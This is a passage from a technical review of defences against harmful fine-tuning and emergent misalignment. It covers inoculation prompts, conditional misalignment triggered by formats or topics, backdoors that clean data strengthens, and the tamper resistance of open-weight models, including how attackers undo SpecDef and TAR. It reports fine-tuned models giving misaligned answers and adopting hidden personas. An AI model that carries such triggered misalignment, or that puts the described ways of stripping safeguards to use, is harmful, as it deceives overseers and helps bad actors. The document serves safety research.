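A later test found a much larger loss of accuracy with AsFT. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned several models on school maths problems. AsFT kept successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat rare, but the model solved only 19.7% of the problems, compared with 41.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B solved 36.6% with AsFT and 69.8% without it. Only Qwen2.5-7B did better with AsFT.

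The geometry suggests a reason for the loss of accuracy. Harmful updates are almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, and useful ones probably are too. If C keeps only one direction, the penalty applies to almost all of any update and mostly limits its size. The loss of accuracy would then depend on how far the task has to move the weights. Penalising ‖ΔW‖² instead would show whether the alignment direction makes any difference.

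### Freezing weights in new coordinates

Freezing the weights that matter most for refusals did little to protect Llama-2-chat in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the coordinates, because information about safety is spread over many individual weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, rotates each matrix before freezing part of it:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the activations that enter each weight matrix W.
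2. Find the orthogonal directions along which these activations are largest, and put them in the columns of U.
3. Train W̃ = WU in place of W. Each column of W̃ describes what the matrix does to one of the new directions.
4. Add up the size of the gradient for each entry of W̃ over the refusals. Freeze the 10% of entries with the highest totals and train the rest.

If a weight matrix has the single row (1, 2) and the refusal activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), the row's coordinate along that direction is 2.2. Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is 0.4. If we freeze the first coordinate and training raises the second by 0.5, the original weights become (0.6, 2.3). Both weights have changed, but the output for the input (3, 4), which lies along the refusal direction, is still 11. For a rank-one update σuvᵀ, freezing the refusal coordinate means keeping v orthogonal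 to the inputs that refusals use. The real method freezes separate entries instead of whole columns, so it protects refusals only partially.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on the maths problems, four kinds of attack succeeded 20.8% of the time on average. WSR-Tune reduced this to 6.9% but also lowered maths accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing important entries without rotating the matrix gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and maths accuracy of 40.4%, so most of the safety benefit here came from the freezing. The rotation mattered more in a Llama-2-7B model that had received separate safety training. Attacks on that model succeeded 53.8% of the time with nothing frozen, 34.0% with a tenth of the original weights frozen without rotation, and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

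The method needs only a set of refusals and one matrix decomposition before training starts. Freezing 1% of the entries worked about as well as freezing 10%, which is some evidence that the rotation concentrates what matters for refusal in a small share of the entries. But these experiments measured only refusals after training on harmless data, not emergent misalignment.

### Penalising changes in the outputs

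Instead of restricting the weights, a developer can penalise changes in the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. The loss becomes

task loss + λ · KL(fine-tuned model, original model)

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this penalty with several other defences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over the four datasets:

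| Defence | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Adding an "evil" persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Mixing in random general examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Mixing in selected general examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
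| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

The last column helps show whether a defence works by stopping the model from learning, even though nobody wants the bad medical advice itself. The KL penalty works partly in this way. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training examples, so it limits what the model learns from them as well as the side effects. When they trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, accuracy reached 30 to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0 or 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

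Weight disentanglement requires the model's answers to stay the same only on prompts outside the training domain. A penalty computed on such prompts would be closer to this condition and would leave the model free to learn the task. However, someone has to choose the prompts, and nothing guarantees good behaviour on the ones left out. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid a backdoor by using a similar penalty on prompts without a trigger.

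Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo's group in which misalignment spread after only a little further training without the KL penalty. A hosting service that lets customers resume training would therefore have to keep applying the penalty.

The persona vector is an activation direction for evil behaviour that the researchers add during training and remove afterwards. It supplies some of the persona that the bad data favours, so the weights learn less of it. Drake and Eberstadt's subtraction had the opposite effect. But the vector badly disrupted reinforcement learning on maths problems. Ordinary training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, while training with the vector at the strength used in the table lowered it to 38.3%.

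### Changing the training data

Mixing in general examples is the simplest defence to add to an existing service. Kaczér and colleagues got good results with 5% extra data, which raises the cost of training by about the same proportion. To select useful examples, they compared the loss of an aligned model with the average loss of several misaligned ones:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

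where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the losses on an answer are 1.5 and 1.0, its score is about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer much less likely, so training on it should pull the model away from misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers removed them. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

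An inoculation prompt changes the context of the bad examples instead of adding good ones. During training, the developer uses a system prompt to request the bad behaviour, for instance by telling the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The developer leaves the prompt out when people use the model. The idea resembles the educational control in the original insecure-code experiment. If the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, the model can fit them with less change to its character.

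The prompt reduced misalignment only modestly in the 7-billion-weight model, though Kaczér and colleagues report a stronger effect at 32 billion. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, and said the company had begun using it to train Claude. Nadaf found that inoculation made the first training step push less towards misaligned answers, and that a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of this effect. But Nadaf didn't train those models to the end, and the first step had already proved a poor guide to which dataset does more damage.

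Filtering the data is another option, but it depends on recognising what to remove. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong maths answers with no harmful content. As the answers became more absurd, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. They then taught the model false versions of 12 news events, using one set of training data that came from instructions to assert the false claim and never admit it was false, and another that came from a description of a world in which the claim was true.

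The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data, compared with at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Misalignment was highest in models that still represented the true fact internally while stating the false one. This is a correlation across only 12 facts, but it suggests that a developer updating a model's knowledge should supply a coherent account instead of bare contradictions. But the model then believes the account, so this is useful only if the new fact is true.

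### Misalignment that returns in context

A low rate on standard questions can mean that training has confined the misalignment to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string:

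| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Replacing most of the bad data with good data therefore barely helped GPT-4o in this format. A topic can also be the cue for misaligned answers. When a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was safe recipes for other dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

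Training on good data after the bad data worked better. After 10,000 helpful chat examples, GPT-4o's rate in the Python format fell to 0.41%, still above the original model's rate of zero.

Inoculation left more of the unwanted behavior in place. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one asking the model to be maximally truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, models were trained on data containing Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while most inoculated models rarely or never did. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated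 models did so almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

Two changes to the training data reduced misaligned answers. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on wrong answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind the answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though a version with the reasoning removed also lowered it, to 6.3%.

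Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a general tendency and others tied to particular contexts, and that these defences mainly remove the general one. Misalignment may become tied to context even without good data in the training set. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models that learned from harmful examples alone to confine misalignment to prompts with a trigger.

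This also complicates the evidence for inoculation. If every training example has an unusual system prompt and the test has none, the model may show anything it learned less often simply because the test looks different from the training data. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* makes this point about seven experimental set-ups, and adds that making the test resemble the training data again can bring back wanted and unwanted traits together. Training with an irrelevant system prompt would be a useful control.

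### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Diluting harmful training data with honest examples can make a model more misaligned under an inoculation prompt. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on simple tasks, all with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, not far above the original model's 4.3%. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and was 4.5% under the normal one. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they probably overstate the final rates.

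The effect was much larger in an experiment on subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these never answered in German. When 100,000 sequences that the ordinary model had written for other users were added to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training on the 5,000 sequences alone for the same number of steps as the combined data had no effect.

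Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training could link German to either. The task makes up much more of the prompt, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change. That link is useless in a chat that mentions Michael but contains no numbers. Clean examples show the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears with the trigger is

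1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, while a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples of the same kind, and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and the share stays at 3%.

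The experiments broadly agree with the formula. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matching clean data with general instructions gave 9.7%, and replacing it with maths problems gave 6.0%. The formula doesn't explain why enough poisoned data worked on its own in a Gemma model. All the language-model experiments used small models, nearly always with LoRA. The usual mixture of bad data and unrelated chat may not strengthen anything. The danger is greatest when good and bad examples look alike except for a consistent marker, such as the inoculation prompt.

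Putting clean answers under the same marker should have the opposite effect, because the marker then no longer predicts the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested this by replacing up to half of the responses under an inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait weakened under that prompt in every set-up.

### Repair after training

Some methods leave training alone and correct the finished model. Adding back a safety vector is one example. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes another, which raises the loss on harmful answers while protecting the loss on useful ones. Its basic step is

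Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the loss on text the model should still handle well. Suppose that g = (1, 1) and that the useful loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The step is then (0.01, 2), so the model changes mainly where useful behaviour is least sensitive. A full Hessian would be far too large, so the researchers approximate H⁻¹ and change only the LoRA weights.

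Three models were fine-tuned on general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 25.5% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% for the original model. The repair reduced this to 3.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repair reduced the rate from 24.7% to 1.5%. Accuracy on school maths didn't fall, though the loss on the fine-tuning task rose slightly.

The repaired model's refusals were still easier to break than the original model's. When the researchers began the answer with a few words that weren't a refusal, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B went on to comply 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The repair therefore seems to restore the model's tendency to begin with a refusal more fully than its tendency to stop once it has started answering.

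Nadaf tried to remove emergent misalignment with three edits to the weights, and all of them failed:

- Nadaf first tried to separate a general tendency to act as a bad character from the ability to depict one on request, and to remove only the tendency. The ability fell at least as much.
- Subtracting the persona component from the updates of three published misaligned models didn't reliably reduce misalignment. That component was only 0.3% of the total weight change, so the edit removed almost nothing.
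- The last edit removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Adding the persona back to the activations produced misalignment at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what came back lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

The last test is demanding, because even a model with no harmful training becomes misaligned when someone injects the persona. Failing the test shows that the edit left the model's representation of the persona intact, but it doesn't by itself show that a harmful tendency remains.

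All three edits took directions from the activations and looked for them in the matrices that write to the residual stream. In those matrices, the directions overlap with the misaligned updates only about as much as chance would predict. Filtering the gradient in the same way also had no effect. These failures therefore don't rule out repairing a model by editing its weights. Nadaf names two untried options: editing the weight directions where the misaligned updates are concentrated, and using gradients to trace the persona back to the weights that produce it. The evidence is also limited because it comes from log-probability margins rather than judged answers.

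### Restricting where training can write

Nadaf tested those concentrated weight directions during training by preventing fine-tuning from moving the weights along eight directions taken from the updates of the misaligned models. This lowered the margin in favour of misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. Judged misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The fall in the margin just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the more cautious analysis, which grouped the results by prompt.

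The constraint also made the model worse at portraying a bad character on request. The margin fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. A novelist using the model might notice this more than the small gain in safety. Removing the persona from the activations during training improved safety far more, but the model also failed to learn its narrow task.

### Testing a claim that misalignment is gone

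Before claiming that a fine-tuned model is safe, a developer should repeat the standard test questions using the formats, subjects and system prompts of the training data. If training used an inoculation prompt, the tests should include that prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite. The developer should also run the same tests on the original model, because some prompts would make any model misbehave. A hosting service can search the training data for likely cues for misbehavior.

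A test for misalignment also needs enough answers to detect a low rate. After later training on good data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned. At that rate, a test with 100 independent answers would find no misalignment about two thirds of the time, and a test with 800 would find none about 4% of the time.

Developers should test the model trained on the final mixture, because a poisoned subset can look harmless on its own. They should measure refusals separately from answers to innocent questions, and their tests should include attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. If customers can train the model further, a short training run on ordinary data without the defence would show whether the protection lasts.

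Evaluations that report a low misalignment rate also need to report the model's coherence and how well it learns unfamiliar tasks. In Kaczér and colleagues' swapped-operator test, the model trained with the KL penalty was about as bad at the new arithmetic as before training.

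## Open weights and people who fine-tune for harm

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it on their own computer, and nobody can make them add safe examples or penalise changes in the model's other answers. Kim and colleagues' method, which freezes weights that matter for refusals, does not help if the person training the model wants the refusals gone. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on someone having central control over it. A company that sells fine-tuning has this control, but the developer of an open model gives it up on release.

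The developer also loses the usual controls on use. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that nobody can restrict access to weights that are already public, or filter the inputs and outputs of a model running on someone else's computer. The developer also can't recall the copies. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights before release. Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to remove that protection by changing the model.

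This matters more as open models become more capable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. Hossain and colleagues (2026) described the leading open models as only several months behind.

### A short path to a harmful model

A harmful model can be very close to the released one in weight space. Chen and colleagues measured how far several versions of Qwen2.5-7B had moved from the original:

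| Version | Norm of the update |
|---|---|
| Qwen's own long-context version | 152.06 |
| Alpaca, larger steps | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, smaller steps | 0.25 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 0.071 |

The harmful fine-tune moved the least, partly because it used the smallest steps.

The theory of optimisation gives a rough idea of how a developer could make this journey harder. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best methods that use only gradients need at worst about

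D√(2L/ε)

steps. Here D is the distance from the released weights to the lowest point, L is the greatest curvature, and ε is how close to the lowest loss the attacker wants to get. With D = 0.1, L = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 45 steps. Doubling the distance doubles the number of steps, and so does making the curvature four times as large. A language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the formula is only a guide.

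A developer can try to increase the distance or the curvature, or remove the harmful ability so thoroughly that no nearby model has it. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), increasing the distance is difficult because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Methods designed to push them further away have not worked well.

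### Training against simulated attackers

An early attempt to put harmful solutions out of reach was TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works as follows:

1. Start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as training to forget hazardous knowledge.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
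3. Compute a gradient that would make the attacked copy worse at the hazardous task.
4. Apply this gradient to the original model, along with another that preserves its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 750 times in the main experiments.

An exact gradient would have to account for how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attacker's update as a fixed shift, which lets it apply the gradient computed at the attacked copy directly to the original weights.

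The choice of training objective mattered greatly. When the researchers trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to do so only for the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. When they trained it to make the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, it eventually learned to do so throughout the simulated attack.

Before TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks the average was only 35.2%. With the best alternative method, accuracy rose to 61.3% after the attacks. But TAR also cut accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, and it did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

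Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks. Rosati and colleagues later confirmed this by fine-tuning a TAR model with five ordinary settings. In four of them, the model's biosecurity score passed 60% within about 130 steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and four other defended versions. They searched for the most damaging settings of each attack, but counted only results that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. At least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to a review they cite, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred.

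### Reshaping the weights to slow training

Rosati and colleagues' own method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), increases the curvature. It multiplies some of a matrix's largest singular values by a large number and adds a second matrix that cancels the change. The model gives the same answers as before but becomes much harder to train.

Suppose a weight in a model multiplies its input by 2. We could replace it with two weights in a row, 2,000 and 0.001, whose product is also 2. Adding 0.001 to the original weight changes the result from 2 to 2.001, but adding 0.001 to the second new weight changes it from 2 to 4. A step size that suited the original model is now far too large, and a step small enough to avoid such jumps may be too small to teach the model anything.

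The researchers applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been trained to forget biosecurity knowledge. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning failed at every step size they tried. After about ten steps, the model was much worse at predicting ordinary text, and its biosecurity score was between 17 and 20%. Before any fine-tuning, even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on general tests by at most one percentage point. Protecting refusals took a multiplier of a million, since some runs at 10,000 still produced a harmful model.

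SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a hospital couldn't train a protected model on its discharge letters. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might block only some kinds of training.

They also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this type of defence by making the model larger. Increasing its size by a factor of k is enough to reduce the largest singular value to its kth root. A singular value of a million would fall to 1,000 in a model twice as large, and to 100 in one three times as large. The increase in size the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier.

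In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large as the protected one. Undoing a multiplier of ten million required one ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This might deter a casual user, but not a well-funded one. The researchers conclude that controlling the speed of training can help prevent accidents but can't provide security against a determined attacker.

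### Filtering hazardous knowledge from pretraining

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning hazardous material. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, which makes that stage a natural place to intervene.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They made a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated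 subjects as the one trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

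Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining good training data may be harder. The dataset and questions they used contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, yet making these and related sets on other subjects reportedly cost over $200,000.

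*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but not others. The effect was stronger in larger models.

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard after pretraining reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt. They note that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model's help.

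Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialised facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering out biology papers would do little to prevent emergent misalignment, because a model can give reckless financial advice without knowing virology.

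### The same model in different coordinates

A later study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), disputes how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. It builds on the fact that different weights can compute the same function, just as 2,000 × 0.001 equals 2. Replacing a model's weights with equivalent ones changes neither its answers nor its knowledge, but can speed up or slow down training.

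They fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' models for 293 steps on biosecurity questions, with and without rewriting them first:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights closed the gap on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it appear slightly more resistant than the filtered model on new questions, though it had lost no knowledge. The researchers conclude that the apparent benefit of filtering was an artefact of how the weights were written.

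This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The rewritten filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, although the difference is uncertain with only three runs per model. An attacker would want whichever version of a model fine-tunes fastest, so the fair comparison is between the best rewriting of each model. The experiment was also far shorter than the original 10,000-step attack, and it used plain gradient descent, for which the effect of rewriting is easiest to predict. The experiment does show that slow fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, and that tests of tamper resistance should try several versions of the same model.

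In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a more active form of filtering. They removed medical text from the normal pretraining data and regularly interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning data as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions. This is a large gain, but the same question applies here, and the result would be more convincing if it survived rewriting the weights.

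### What a wide basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues' theorem seems to offer something stronger, a limit on the damage any fine-tune can do. It applies when the user adds random noise to the model's weights before running it. The proof is fairly simple.

Imagine many noisy copies of the original model and many noisy copies of the fine-tuned one. They form two clouds in weight space, each with a spread of σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance r apart. If r is much smaller than σ, the clouds overlap almost completely. Every copy scores between 0 and 1, so the average scores of the two clouds can't differ by more than the clouds themselves do. This gives a maximum loss of

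r / (σ√(2π))

With σ = 0.003 and r = 0.0015, the loss is at most 0.20, so an original score of 0.90 can't fall below 0.70.

The stronger version, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), comes from the worst case, where a flat boundary separates the copies that refuse from those that comply and fine-tuning moves straight towards it. If 90% of the original copies refuse, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud. Fine-tuning that moves the centre by 0.5σ leaves it 0.78σ from the boundary, so 78% of the copies still refuse.

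The theorem covers every possible fine-tune because it depends only on how far the weights move, but the person training the model chooses that distance. Chen and colleagues give the guaranteed range for Qwen2.5-7B as about 0.01. At that distance, with σ = 0.003 and an original score of 0.9, the formula guarantees a refusal rate of only 2%. Their harmful fine-tune moved the weights by 0.071, where the guarantee is practically zero. An attacker could also leave out the noise that the theorem requires.

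A wider basin would extend the guarantee, but not nearly enough. To guarantee that at least half the refusals survive a move of 0.071, σ would have to be about 0.055, 18 times as large. In one of the researchers' tests, random changes of only about 0.006 per weight reduced the model's coding score to zero.

Developers can widen the basin by adding noise during pretraining. When Chen and colleagues did this with a small GPT-2 model and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, its loss on text like its pretraining data rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 without the noise. The model still learned the Alpaca data almost as quickly as before. This helps someone who wants to add a skill without losing others, but it suggests a wide basin wouldn't stop someone from teaching the model to cause harm.

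### Before release, at upload and before use

Only the developer can affect what an attacker does in private. It can filter the pretraining data and, before release, fine-tune its own model for harm to see how dangerous the result would be. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence in 2025 that leading developers of open models were testing them thoroughly with the safeguards removed. OpenAI was an exception. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss that year, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. If such a test finds a serious danger, the developer can still keep the weights private.

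Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, says in its documentation that it automatically scans files for malware, unsafe code in Python's pickle file format, and leaked passwords or keys. These scans protect the computer that loads the file, but they don't test whether the model gives harmful answers.

A platform could also ask uploaders to name the original model, check that the weights are consistent with that claim, and examine the update. Weight-based detectors aren't accurate enough to justify removing models automatically, but they could help the platform decide which models to test. None of this would stop someone who trains a harmful model for their own use, because they don't need to upload it.

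Unlike the platform, a company that wants to deploy a downloaded model knows how it will use the model, so it is in the best position to look for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It can also refuse to use a fine-tune whose origin is unknown. If the fine-tune adds little, the company can avoid the problem by using the original model.

### A compute threshold for modifiers

Regulators face a similar difficulty deciding which fine-tunes to cover. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original generally becomes a provider, with legal duties for the modification. This threshold separates large projects that produce what is practically a new model from the many small adaptations.

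Narrow fine-tunes fall far below this threshold. For full training of the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would reach the threshold at about 183 billion. The researchers' own unusually long attack on these models used 305 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of that.

Emergent misalignment takes much less data. Nadaf misaligned a Qwen2.5 model with a mixture of four kinds of bad data that contained only about 230,000 tokens. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and a third of that is about 26 million times the size of Nadaf's mixture.

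Lowering the threshold enough to include such a fine-tune would also include almost every hobbyist and small company that adapts a model. A limit on how far the weights move would not identify harmful fine-tunes any better, because the harmful update to Qwen2.5-7B moved the weights only about 1/2,000 as far as the update that produced Qwen's own long-context version.
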